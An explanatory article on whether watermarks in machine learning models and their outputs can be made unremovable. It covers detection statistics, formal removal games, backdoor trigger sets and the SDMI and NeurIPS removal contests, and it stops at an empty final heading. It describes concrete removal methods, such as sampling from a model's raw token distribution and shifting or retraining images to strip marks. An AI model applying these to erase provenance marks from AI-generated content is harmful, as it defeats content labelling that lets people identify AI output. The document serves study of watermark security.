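# Theoretical limits on unremovable watermarks in machine learning models

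## What a model watermark is and how it is detected

A model watermark is a hidden signal that lets the owner of a machine learning model show that the model, or a text or image it produced, came from them. The owner keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can run a detector to find the signal. To everyone else, the marked model should look and perform like an ordinary one. The idea comes from the older practice of hiding ownership marks in images, audio and video. Much of the theory concerns unremovability, which means that no one can remove the signal without ruining the model or output that carries it.

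Owners watermark models for different reasons. Training a large model takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing time, but anyone can copy the finished file. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes how a customer can obtain a legal copy and redistribute it against the licence, or a user of a paid service can send it enough queries to train an imitation. The rights holder generally bears the burden of proof, and a watermark can supply evidence. An owner who hands out several copies can also give each its own mark, so that a leaked copy can be traced to whoever leaked it. Some owners care more about marking a model's output than the model itself. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company marks the text of its Claude models to comply with the EU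 AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers to mark AI-generated content.

### Where the mark sits

The oldest kind of mark for neural networks is a weight watermark, a signal in the model's parameters. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid 256 bits in one layer of an image classifier. Their key is a matrix of random numbers with one row per bit. To read a bit, the owner multiplies the layer's averaged weights by the matching row, adds up the products, and writes 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. An extra term in the training objective pushes these sums towards the chosen bits. The mark did not raise the network's test error, which was 7.97% with the mark and 8.04% without it.

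Reading those bits requires the suspect model's weights, which a thief running a private service is unlikely to hand over. The owner can avoid this problem with a trigger set, a collection of secret inputs on which the marked model gives prearranged, usually wrong, answers. The weights still carry the mark, but the owner detects it by querying the model. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) gave random labels to 100 abstract images (one was labeled "automobile") and trained a classifier on them together with its ordinary data. On a ten-class task, the marked model gave the prearranged label for all 100 images and an unmarked model did so for 7%, while both scored between 93% and 94% on ordinary test images.

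An output watermark is a statistical signal in generated text or images. In text, it usually comes from the sampling code. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate routine picks one at random. The watermark changes how that routine picks. Claude's version follows SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method. If "overcast" and "grey" would both work, a key and the few preceding words determine the random number used to choose between them. Someone with the key can later check whether a passage fits the choices the key would have produced.

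An attacker who has a model's weights can avoid a watermark applied by the sampling code by writing their own sampling code. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) explains that if the model's own distribution for the next token is $p$, the service samples from an altered distribution $f(p)$. Someone with the weights can compute $p$ and sample from it directly, which removes the mark completely without any training or loss of quality. The same attack works on DAWN, a trigger-set scheme for classifiers, because the server adds the mark by deliberately giving false answers to a small share of queries and recording them. Even a customer without the weights may be able to weaken a mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that several older Claude models may not reliably mark their text when the user changes sampling settings such as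 temperature.

A text watermark can sit in the weights instead. *OpenStamp* (2026) writes the signal into the model's last layer, which turns internal activations into scores for each token, so that ordinary sampling produces marked text. An attacker then has to change the model, which may not be hard. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the text watermarks for open weights that existed in early 2025 against compression, pruning, merging with another model and further training, all routine changes that ordinary users also make. No scheme survived all of them.

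### Detection as a statistical test

A detector measures how unlikely the evidence would be if there were no watermark, because almost any evidence it finds could have arisen by chance. The clearest example is the green-list scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023).

Before each token, the sampling code feeds the preceding token or tokens into a pseudorandom function, a keyed function that no efficient observer can tell from a random one. The code uses the output to split the vocabulary into green and red tokens, so the split changes with the context. It then adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token and samples as usual. If many continuations are about equally good, this tilts the choice strongly towards green. If only one is sensible ("Obama" after "Barack"), its lead is too large for $\delta$ to matter, and the model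 outputs it whatever its colour.

The detector needs only the key and the text. It recomputes the split at each position and counts the green tokens. Write $T$ for the number of tokens, $\gamma$ for the green share of the vocabulary and $G$ for the count. A writer who knows nothing of the key should hit green about $\gamma T$ times, and the test statistic is the distance from that expectation in standard deviations:

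$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that 130 of 200 tokens turn out green, where 100 are expected by chance. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 7.07$, so $z = 30/7.07 \approx 4.2$. Under the normal approximation, about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. If the share of green tokens stays at 65%, the score rises with length. A 50-token passage reaches only $z \approx 2.1$, as would about one in 60 unmarked passages, while an 800-token passage reaches 8.5.

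The owner chooses a detection threshold that balances two kinds of error. A false positive is an unmarked text that the detector flags. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at $z = 4$, for a theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, so a platform that scanned a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 30. A false negative is a marked text that the detector misses. With $\delta = 2$ and passages of about 200 tokens, their detector caught 98.4% of marked texts. With $\delta = 1$, it caught 77%, and 50% when they raised the threshold to 5. Most of the misses were passages where the model had little choice of words, such as near-copies of memorised text. Anthropic describes the same weakness in Claude's mark, which is sparse in factual passages and in code.

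The theoretical false positive rate may be unreliable because it assumes that every token is an independent coin toss, and real text repeats itself. If "Barack Obama" is green, an article that uses the name forty times gets forty green tokens from one toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase once. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the measured rate for the $z$-test was consistently higher than the theoretical one, and attributes the difference to the normal approximation. The approximation probably explains only a small part of the difference at 200 tokens. If 130 of them are green, the exact binomial calculation gives a rate of about 1 in 75,000, compared with 1 in 90,000 from the normal approximation.

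The tests for weight watermarks and trigger sets both count matches and compare the total with a threshold. An unrelated network should match about 128 of Uchida and colleagues' 256 bits by chance, and about 10 of 100 random labels on a ten-class task. The owner sets the threshold somewhere between the chance level and a perfect match. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of watermarks for image classifiers, defines a mark as removed once the share of matching bits or labels falls below the threshold, so an attacker does not have to erase every trace. In the green-list tests, the average marked passage had about 160 green tokens out of 200, and an attacker would have to bring that down to 128 to get it past the detector.

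### What the attacker has to work with

Whether a watermark can be removed depends on who is trying to remove it. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak schemes, which resist a stated list of changes, from strong schemes, which resist every attacker who has bounded computing power and wants to preserve quality. Resistance to a stated list is usually called robustness, and it is a much weaker guarantee than unremovability. Lukas and colleagues ran a large collection of attacks on eleven schemes that were claimed to be robust. Each scheme failed against at least one attack, although no single published attack defeated all eleven. The attacker can be described by five quantities.

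Attackers differ first in their access to the model, which can be white-box (they have the weights and code) or black-box (they can only send inputs and read outputs). A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. Access to the detector also matters, since an attacker who can submit a text and see the verdict learns whether an edit has worked. This is one reason for owners to be careful about who can use their detectors. Anthropic, for example, offers its own only in a private preview to regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations.

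Knowledge of the scheme is separate from access. Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows the algorithm but not the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate how much the key helps an attacker when a text has 1,000 tokens, all of them green. An attacker who can compute the lists and changes 200 tokens can spoil up to 400, because each change also reshuffles the list for the next token. That leaves 600 green tokens and $z \approx 6.3$. An attacker who makes the same number of changes without the key spoils about 200 on average, which leaves $z$ near 19. Neither attack removes the watermark, but the attacker with the key brings $z$ much closer to the detection threshold.

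Attackers also differ in the data they have. Lukas and colleagues distinguish those with some correctly labelled examples from the model's own domain, those with unlabelled examples from that domain, and those with labelled examples from a different one. They cap the labelled portion at a third of the data, reasoning that anyone with plenty of labelled data could train a model and would have no need to steal one.

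The compute an attack needs is easiest to judge as a share of the compute used in the original training. Lukas and colleagues call an attack fast if it takes less than a quarter of the time needed to train an unmarked model from scratch, and slow if it takes more than three quarters. A slow attack saves little computing time, but it may still be worth running for someone who lacks the data to train their own model.

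The last quantity is how much quality the attacker is willing to lose. Without a limit on this loss, removing a watermark is trivial, because setting every weight to zero removes any watermark, though it also destroys the model. For a classifier, the natural measure is the drop in test accuracy. Generated text is harder to score, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker need not even preserve its meaning. For example, a student with a watermarked essay only needs an unmarked essay that would earn the same grade.

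Theorems about removal define these quantities as cryptography does, relative to a security parameter $n$, which is roughly the length of the key. An attacker is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$. For $n = 128$, that is about two million steps, whereas trying every key takes $2^{128}$ steps, a number with 39 digits. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as $n$ grows. The chance of guessing the key in one try, $2^{-n}$, is negligible, and so is an efficient attacker's chance of guessing it in as many tries as time allows. A fixed false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 is not negligible, because it does not shrink as $n$ grows.

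A hardness assumption is an unproved statement that no efficient algorithm can solve a particular problem except with negligible probability. The secret-key version of the green-list scheme assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the output of a function such as the AES cipher from random numbers. A security proof shows that any efficient attack that breaks the scheme could be turned into an efficient algorithm for solving the hard problem. If the assumption is true, the scheme is therefore secure against any efficient attacker within the limits set by the theorem.

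Those limits matter because requiring the attacker to be efficient does not rule out the most obvious attack, which is to train a new model. Adi and colleagues model training as a polynomial-time procedure, and they note that an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited correctly labelled data can always train an unmarked model. No watermark can prevent this, so any guarantee against removal has to restrict the attacker in some way. Under which limits on access, knowledge, data, compute and permitted loss of quality can an owner rule out removal?

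## How unremovability was first defined for neural networks

Researchers formally defined the removal of watermarks from pictures and films about a decade before they did so for neural networks. Hopper, Molnar and Wagner (2007), in *From Weak to Strong Watermarking*, assumed a metric under which objects that look or sound alike are a small distance apart. An attacker with bounded running time receives a marked object and removes the mark by producing an unmarked object within a fixed distance $\delta$ of it. Shooting a different film therefore does not count as removing the mark from the original.

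Owners of neural networks care mainly about what a model can do, and two networks with very different weights can perform equally well. In 2018, Adi and colleagues defined unremovability for classifiers alongside their trigger-set scheme. Their definition requires the attacker's model to be accurate but not to resemble the marked one. The attacker may therefore return any accurate classifier, wherever it came from, which makes the definition much harder to satisfy.

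### The removal game

The definition starts from a ground-truth function $f$, which gives each input the label that a human would give it. Training is an efficient randomised algorithm that can ask for the true label of any input and that outputs a model. A model is $\varepsilon$-accurate if it mislabels at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs that have a true label. A watermarking scheme adds three more efficient algorithms:

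- KeyGen outputs a secret marking key $mk$ and a verification key $vk$, which the owner can publish.
- Mark takes a model $M$ and the key $mk$, and outputs a marked model $\hat{M}$.
- Verify takes both keys and a suspect model, and outputs 1 if the mark is there and 0 if it is not.

In the trigger-set scheme, $mk$ contains a trigger set of $n$ inputs with their wrong labels, and Verify outputs 1 if the suspect model gives those labels on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the set. The removal game then runs as follows:

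1. The owner trains $M$, runs KeyGen and produces the marked model $\hat{M}$.
2. The attacker receives $\hat{M}$ with all its weights, the key $vk$, and the right to ask for the true label of any input. The attacker also knows how the scheme works, but does not have $mk$.
3. The attacker returns a model $\tilde{M}$.
4. The attacker wins if $\tilde{M}$ is about as accurate as $M$ and Verify outputs 0 on it.

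A scheme is unremovable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. Adi and colleagues also require non-trivial ownership, which means that nobody can prepare a key pair in advance that passes verification on a model they have not seen. They also require unforgeability, which means that someone who has $vk$ but not $mk$ cannot produce a marking key that passes verification with $vk$.

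The attacker receives $vk$, so $vk$ must not reveal the trigger set. Anyone who knows the trigger inputs can train the model to give other answers on them. To hide the trigger set, Adi and colleagues build $vk$ out of commitments. The owner commits to a value $x$ by picking a random string $r$ and publishing a bit string computed from both. Others can learn nothing useful about $x$ from the published string, and the owner cannot later pass it off as a commitment to a different value. KeyGen commits separately to each trigger input and each label, so $vk$ is a list of $2n$ commitments.

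In a dispute, the owner gives a judge the trigger set and the random strings. Verify checks that the commitments open correctly and that the suspect model gives the committed labels. It also checks that the labels are wrong, because otherwise a cheat could commit to ordinary images with correct labels and claim ownership of any accurate classifier. The commitments also need a public date, or a claimant could study a model first and then choose inputs it misclassifies. Marks in a network's internal states carry the same risk. *MeMark* (2026), a scheme for networks that compute with discrete spikes, requires the owner to publish a timestamped commitment before releasing the model, since a dishonest claimant with the weights could otherwise pick a key that already matches.

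### Why retraining wins

Under the game's rules, the attacker can ignore $\hat{M}$ and $vk$ and train a new model with the owner's training algorithm, which is efficient and needs only true labels. The new model is about as accurate as $M$, because the same algorithm produced both. Verify will output 0 unless the new model gives the trigger images their prearranged labels by chance. With ten classes, 100 trigger images and a tolerance of ten misses, a model that labels those images at random passes with a probability below $10^{-77}$.

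If Verify output 1 on the retrained model, that would be a false positive, because nobody marked that model. Any scheme with a low false positive rate therefore fails the definition as it stands.

A similar obstacle appears in quantum copy protection, which aims to distribute programs as quantum states that nobody can duplicate. Aaronson, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* that this cannot work if an attacker can learn the program from its inputs and outputs. The attacker can run the protected program on several inputs, reconstruct an ordinary version and copy that.

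### Persistency

Adi and colleagues exclude retraining by limiting the attacker's time. Their condition, persistency, applies to a backdoor, meaning a trigger set together with its wrong labels. Suppose that an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ takes the marked model and, in time $t$, outputs an $\varepsilon$-accurate model without the backdoor. The backdoor is persistent if any such $\mathcal{A}$ would also output an $\varepsilon$-accurate model in time $t$ when started from any other model $N$, however bad. (The published condition speaks of an output that is "accurate on" the backdoor. This has to mean that the backdoor is gone, since otherwise an algorithm that returned its input unchanged would violate the condition.)

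An algorithm that can turn random weights into a good classifier is a training algorithm. Persistency therefore means that starting from the marked weights makes it no easier to obtain a good unmarked model than starting from random weights.

The proof of unremovability assumes that nobody can produce an $\varepsilon$-accurate model from scratch in time $t$, where $t$ is much shorter than the usual training time. It then supposes that an attacker can remove the watermark in about time $t$. The proof replaces the commitments in $vk$, one input and label at a time, with commitments to an unrelated trigger set. Because commitments hide their contents, each replacement barely changes the attacker's chance of success. After $n$ replacements, $vk$ contains no information about the real trigger set, so the attack must work without that information. By persistency, the same attack would turn a useless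 model into an accurate one in time $t$, which contradicts the assumption.

This reduction is valid, but most of the difficulty is in establishing its premise. Adi and colleagues do not prove that training on abstract images, or any other procedure, gives a real network a persistent backdoor, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. If fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) could remove a mark with 5% of the original training compute, the same short run from random weights would presumably produce a poor model, so the backdoor would not be persistent. Any removal attack that benefits substantially from starting with the marked weights is a similar counterexample, and people usually fine-tune a model precisely to benefit from its existing weights.

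The theorem also covers fewer attackers than the game, which allows any polynomial running time. The proof applies only to attackers who need much less time than training takes. It sets no threshold for "much less", so it is unclear whether an attack that takes half as long as training would count.

Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that persistency does not hold. Their attack removes the watermark using public data, without access to the true labels, the trigger set or the model's parameters. Because the attack takes about as long as training a network, it does not contradict the time-bounded condition. It does defeat an alternative condition that Adi and colleagues mention but do not develop, in which the attacker has unlimited computing power and restricted access to true labels. Shafieinejad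 and colleagues also report that an attacker with the model's weights can run a significantly faster version, which poses a greater threat to the time-bounded condition.

### What the early experiments tested

Adi and colleagues tested removal by fine-tuning, and gave the attacker as many training examples and passes over the data as the original training had used. They updated either the last layer or the whole network, both with and without first resetting the last layer to random values. Networks that had learned the trigger set from the start of training kept roughly the same trigger accuracy under all four procedures. Networks marked after ordinary training were less resistant to removal, and on a 100-class task their trigger accuracy fell sharply when the attacker reset the last layer and retrained the whole network.

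Moving a model to new data damaged the watermark more. After 20 passes over a different image collection, a ten-class model still gave 72 of the 100 prearranged labels, and a 100-class model gave 62. Both results are far above chance and would probably persuade a judge. But the ten-class model mislabelled about 18% of its new test images. If $\varepsilon$ is set to that error rate, Verify allows 18 misses, and the model had 28, so the watermark counts as removed under the formal rule.

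The experiments gave the attacker ample resources but tested only simple attacks. All the fine-tuning used the learning rate from the end of the original training, which was well below the starting rate. An attacker could use a higher rate or a method designed to remove backdoors. According to Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, later attacks showed that fine-tuning can remove most trigger-set watermarks.

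Ngo and colleagues also found that removal may not be final. When they retrained a fine-tuned model on its original clean data, without the trigger set, some of the lost labels came back. For some types of trigger image, accuracy returned to 100% if fine-tuning had not moved the weights too far. The attacker wins the removal game as soon as Verify outputs 0, but an owner who could first retrain the suspect model might still prove ownership. This would require either a service that lets customers fine-tune its model or a neutral party with access to the weights.

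### Other ways to exclude retraining

Limiting the attacker's time is attractive because it matches what the owner stands to lose. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) assumes an attacker who has the original training data and knows which layers carry the mark, but has limited computing power. But a time limit depends on how fast anyone could train an equally good model, which is an empirical guess and changes as hardware and methods improve.

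Another approach is to limit data. Lukas and colleagues limit the attacker's labelled examples but not the attacker's computing power. *T2S* (2026) considers an attacker who sees only the model's answers, and limits the number of queries. Limiting true labels alone is not enough, because the marked model is $\varepsilon$-accurate, so an attacker with plenty of unlabelled images can use it to produce labels nearly as good as the true ones. This is why the attack of Shafieinejad and colleagues needs no true labels. A limit on data therefore has to cover queries and unlabelled inputs as well, and a query limit does little to restrict an attacker who has the weights and can run the model privately.

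Theorists have also restricted what the attacker knows, how large a computation the attacker can run, and how far the attacker may move the weights:

- Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, assume that the attacker is uncertain about the ideal model from which the owner made the marked one.
- Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, bound the size of the attacker's circuit, which allows finer distinctions than polynomial time does.
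- Some trigger-set schemes, which Ngo and colleagues summarise, come with a guarantee for every model within a fixed distance of the marked weights.

The limit on distance is the closest to what Hopper and colleagues did for media. It excludes retraining because a fresh training run will almost certainly produce weights too far from the original. The owner also does not have to estimate an attacker's resources. But a real attacker can exceed the limit, and a model outside it may work just as well.

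Many watermarking schemes set no clear limit on the attacker. Of the eleven that Lukas and colleagues compared, only the one by Adi and colleagues restricted the attacker's running time. Three were claimed to resist any removal attack, which cannot be true unless something prevents the attacker from retraining. The claims for the other seven did not specify whether they covered attackers who train a new model on the marked model's answers.

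### Removal as a worst-case problem

All of these definitions concern whether a particular kind of attacker is likely to succeed. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, instead considers whether a suitable unmarked model exists at all, and states this as a yes-or-no problem. The input is a network $N$, a region $A$ of ordinary inputs described by linear inequalities, a list of trigger inputs outside $A$ with their prearranged outputs, and a size limit $s$. The answer is yes if some network $N'$ with at most $s$ nodes agrees with $N$ everywhere on $A$ but gives a different output on at least one trigger input.

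The simpler problem of deciding whether two given networks agree on all of $A$ belongs to the class co-NP, where every "no" has a short proof. Here the proof is a single input on which the networks differ. Removal asks whether there exists a network $N'$ that agrees with the given network for all inputs in $A$. Problems of this form, "there exists" followed by "for all", make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written $\Sigma_2^P$. Wurm shows that removal belongs there if the weights of $N'$ have bounded precision, so that one can write down a candidate in reasonable space. Whether this still holds without the restriction is an open question.

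An equivalence checker is a program that takes $N$ and one candidate $N'$ and decides whether they agree on $A$. If they agree and $N'$ misses a trigger label, the attacker has succeeded. If they disagree, that candidate has failed, but another might succeed. A single run therefore can't show that the mark is unremovable, because the definition requires every network of size up to $s$ to fail.

Wurm concludes that ownership claims based on watermarks rest on a $\Sigma_2^P$ assumption. This seems too generous to the owner, because placing removal in $\Sigma_2^P$ only shows that it is no harder than the hardest problems in that class. Wurm conjectures that removal is one of those hardest problems but does not prove it, and even with a proof, many cases could still be easy.

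For networks of ReLU nodes, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the problem is easy if the size limit $s$ allows one more node per hidden layer than $N$ has. An unmarked substitute then always exists. Each trigger input lies outside $A$, so it violates some inequality $a \cdot x \le b$ that helps to define $A$. An extra node in the first hidden layer that computes $\max(0,\, a \cdot x - b)$ outputs zero everywhere on $A$ and a positive number at that trigger input. One extra node in each later hidden layer carries this number forward, and the output layer adds a large multiple of it to one of the outputs. The new network agrees with $N$ on all of $A$ and gives the wrong answer to the owner's query.

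An attacker in the removal game has a harder task than solving Wurm's problem, because the attacker is not given the trigger inputs or an exact description of the ordinary ones. The security of a trigger set depends on this missing knowledge and on how hard it is to work around, neither of which is part of Wurm's problem.

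## Music and image watermarks that were broken

In 2000 the music industry also counted on attackers not knowing how its watermarks worked. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, wanted portable players to check every song for a mark and reject marked songs that someone had compressed, as people did to share them online. That September it gave the public three weeks to break six candidate technologies, four of which were watermarks.

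### The SDMI challenge

For each watermark, contestants received three two-minute clips: an unmarked song, the same song with the mark, and a different marked song. They had to produce a version of the third clip that sounded the same but in which SDMI's detector found no mark. This is close to the definition that Hopper and colleagues later gave, with human hearing as the measure of distance. SDMI did not explain how the marks worked. Contestants could send attempts to an online checker, which returned only a pass or a fail.

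Edward Felten of Princeton led a group that entered the contest but gave up any claim to the prize of $10,000 per technology, because winners had to agree in writing not to discuss their findings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, McGregor and colleagues, 2001) describes how the group attacked all four watermarks.

They began by comparing the two versions of the first song. For the watermark that SDMI labelled A, they cut both versions into short frames and computed the frequency content of each frame, $X$ for the unmarked version and $Y$ for the marked one. The ratio $H = Y/X$ shows what marking did to each frequency. They divided the frequency content of each frame of the third clip by the same $H$ and turned the result back into sound, which passed the checker. The attack required almost no understanding of the watermark. It presumably worked because marking had changed both songs in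 much the same way.

Further analysis showed that the mark consisted of pairs of very short echoes whose delays changed every fiftieth of a second. The pattern of changes seemed to repeat every 16 frames and was probably the secret key. A patent search found a matching design from Aris, a company that had become part of Verance.

The same comparison revealed two more marks. Watermark B left narrow gaps in the spectrum near 2,800 and 3,500 Hz, which the group filled with random values. Watermark C added short bursts of sound around 1,350 Hz. In one attack, the group filtered out that band. In another, they shifted the pitch of the whole clip by about a quartertone, which moved the bursts away from the frequency where the detector presumably looked for them.

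The paper describes no analysis of the last watermark, F. The group slightly stretched and squeezed the clip in time, using a delay that rose and fell every 3.3 seconds and never exceeded 0.6 milliseconds. They had designed this delay to undo a distortion in watermark A, so they expected the result to sound about as good as music carrying watermark A.

SDMI disputed the result. BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000) reported that, after 447 submissions, SDMI's director said three of the six technologies had survived and two had been hacked. It also reported that the judges could not repeat one of those two attacks on other music. The vendor had withdrawn the sixth technology. eWeek's *Sound Hack?* reported that the official count of successful hacks later fell to one. Much of the disagreement was about sound quality, which SDMI tested with expert listeners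 known as "golden ears". An attack on Verance's mark failed that test by two votes to one, according to a Salon article excerpted by Linux Today.

Felten's group replied that SDMI was deciding who could claim the prize, while the group had asked whether pirates could defeat the watermarks. SDMI's checker had accepted their attacks on all four watermarks. The evidence on sound quality is weaker. Both attacks on watermark C passed the listening test, but Craver and colleagues conceded that the sound quality of some of the other attacks was debatable. They said they could refine the attacks if they had more marked music.

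The recording industry, SDMI and Verance threatened to sue the researchers if they published their paper, and Felten (2001) announced in April 2001 that they were withdrawing it from a conference. After the researchers sued, the industry promised not to take action over a presentation in August, according to the digital rights group EFF (2002).

The challenge exposed two general weaknesses. One is that an attacker with both a marked and an unmarked copy of one song can learn enough to strip the mark from other songs. Owners can reduce this risk by never releasing unmarked copies and by varying the key, though varying the key is awkward if every player has to recognise every mark.

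The other is that a mark too faint to hear may not survive changes that are also too faint to hear. The designer has to anticipate every such change, because an attacker needs only one that works. The group argued in its FAQ, which Horns (2000) reposted in *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*, that only creativity limits how many ways a clip can be slightly modified. The group expected to break improved versions too, partly because every player would contain a detector that attackers could take apart or use to test their attempts.

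### Small distortions that desynchronise a detector

Faintness alone does not make a mark easy to remove. Suppose an owner adds a random sequence of +1s and −1s, $w_1, \dots, w_N$, scaled down until nobody can perceive it, to $N$ sound samples or pixels. The detector multiplies the received signal by the same sequence, position by position, and adds up the products. Measured in units of the mark's strength, the mark contributes

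$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2 = N.$$

Random noise of the same strength contributes only about $\sqrt{N}$, because most of its terms cancel. For $N = 1{,}000$, the noise contributes about 32, compared with 1,000 for the watermark, so an attacker who only adds noise achieves very little.

If the attacker shifts the signal by one position, the detector multiplies each $w_i$ by its neighbour, and the mark's contribution, $\sum w_i w_{i+1}$, also falls to about $\sqrt{N}$ in size. The mark is still at full strength, but it no longer lines up with the detector's copy.

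Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn built attacks on this principle in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (1998). For sound, they cut a recording into chunks of 500 samples and deleted or duplicated one sample at random in each. Listeners could barely notice the changes after filtering. For images, they wrote StirMark, a program that stretches, shears, shifts and rotates a picture by tiny random amounts and then recomputes its pixels. A stronger setting also bends the picture slightly and then compresses it.

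A watermark from the electronics company NEC adjusts the 1,000 largest frequency components of an image. The program StirMark reduced the similarity between the embedded mark and the recovered one from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the detection threshold. According to the University of Cambridge's *StirMark* page, the program could defeat the marks of every tool its author had managed to find, "more or less reliably".

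A detector can counter the attack by trying many alignments, but each one gives an unmarked image another chance to match. Trying 10,000 alignments can multiply the false positive rate by up to 10,000, so the owner has to raise the threshold. Some marks avoid the problem. Echo hiding, for example, survived the attack on sound samples, probably because an echo moves with the sound it copies. Petitcolas and colleagues had to write a separate attack that estimated the echo's delay and strength and then subtracted the echo.

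They left open whether any scheme could withstand an attacker who chooses the distortion after seeing the scheme. They did not expect a general solution but thought practical marks were probably feasible for most realistic uses.

### Film watermarks that stayed in use

Film studios have had more success with marks that trace leaks. They put a different mark in each screener, an advance copy sent to a reviewer or awards voter, and have identified leakers by reading the mark in a pirated copy. InternetNews' *Princeton Team Cracks SDMI* reports Felten's view that watermarks can help show ownership and track files, but that a detector in every player makes the pirate's job much easier.

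A studio tracing a leak can keep its detector private, so recipients cannot check whether an edit has removed the mark. Each recipient normally has one copy and no unmarked version to compare it with, although two recipients could compare theirs. The studio also knows who received each copy, and it does not need to catch everyone. If most leakers are careless, a mark that an expert could remove will still identify many of them and discourage others. These successes show that the mark works against the people who usually leak films, but they give little evidence of whether it would survive a skilled attacker.

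Cinavia seems a better counterexample because, like SDMI's system, it relies on detectors in consumers' players. Verance, whose technology SDMI had tested, developed it as an inaudible mark in film soundtracks. A compliant Blu-ray player stops playback when it finds the mark in an unauthorised copy. According to Philips' *What is Cinavia from Verance and how does it work?* (2017), all Blu-ray players have had to include Cinavia since February 2012. A company notice published by the television standards body ATSC (2016) put the number of protected devices at over 300 million, and Samsung still described the system as in use in October 2020.

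Cinavia, unlike SDMI, had control over the players. *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks* describes it as a required element of the copy protection system for Blu-ray discs, so a manufacturer could not leave it out of a licensed player. Any computer, by contrast, could already play music files without SDMI's permission. But the Blu-ray licence did not cover every device that plays films, and AnandTech's *Cinavia DRM* notes that viewers could avoid the mark by using an ordinary computer or a $40 media player with no detector. Pirates therefore had little reason to try to remove the mark, so its long life is weak evidence that removal was hard.

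### Recent attacks on image watermarks

Newer image watermarks use neural networks and are much harder to disturb than the ones StirMark defeated. "Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, tested several of them. Ding, An and colleagues write in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* that 298 teams made 2,722 submissions. The top five teams in each of two tracks removed the mark from at least 89% of images on average.

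Each track had 300 marked images. In the "beige-box" track, contestants knew the watermarking method but not its settings, and in the "black-box" track they knew nothing about it. These names refer to knowledge of the method, not access to a model. The organisers set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. They measured quality by combining eight scores, most of which compare the attacked images with the marked ones. Teams could submit to the leaderboard up to five times a day, which gave them some feedback from the detector.

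Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues won both tracks. In *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), they report removing 95.7% of the marks in the black-box track, and their beige-box score implies 96.3%. The published totals equal $\sqrt{A^2 + Q^2}$, where $A$ is the share of marks still detected and $Q$ is the loss of quality, so a few surviving marks add little to the total. An earlier version of the beige-box attack left only 2.3% of marks detectable, but the team accepted 3.7% in exchange for better-looking images.

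Both of SDMI's weaknesses reappear in the winning attacks. One of the beige-box watermarks was a version of StegaStamp, in which a neural network hides a message in a finished picture. The team had no unmarked originals of the contest images, so they generated 1,000 pictures of their own. They used a public copy of StegaStamp to make two marked versions of each, one with a random 100-bit message and one with every bit of that message flipped. They then trained a network to turn the first version into the second, which took under two hours on one graphics processor. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes another team's attack, which removed the mark from all 150 test images.

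The other beige-box watermark was a version of Tree-Ring, which hides a ring-shaped pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model gradually turns into a picture. Shamshad and colleagues moved each picture seven pixels sideways and restored the seven columns at the left edge from the original. At most 11 of the 300 beige-box images still triggered a detector, so even if all 11 carried Tree-Ring, the shift defeated it in more than 90% of cases. The shift also lowered scores that compare pictures pixel by pixel, although a viewer would hardly notice the change.

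*MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more limited attacker, who does not know the scheme, cannot access the detector and has no matching pairs. The attack uses a public diffusion model to estimate the noise from which a picture started. It then adjusts a compressed version of the picture until that version no longer correlates with the noise, while penalising visible changes. Across eight watermarks that carry a message, the attack reduced the average share of correctly recovered bits from 99.8% to 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

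That average somewhat overstates how complete the attack was, because results for individual schemes range from 42% to 65%, and those below 50% partly cancel those above it. The results typically differ from chance by about seven percentage points. If 65 bits of a 100-bit message match, an unmarked image would match at least as many about once in 570 tries. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would still flag the image, but one that required a match four standard deviations above chance would not. Tree-Ring remained detectable in 43% of images at a 1% false positive rate, so this general attack probably did worse against it than a seven-pixel shift.

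Cao and colleagues also removed Google's SynthID mark from all 20 images they tested. Six of the seven older attacks they tried did too, but scored lower on image quality. With only 20 images, the result is still consistent with the mark surviving in up to about one in seven.

### How far the comparison with models goes

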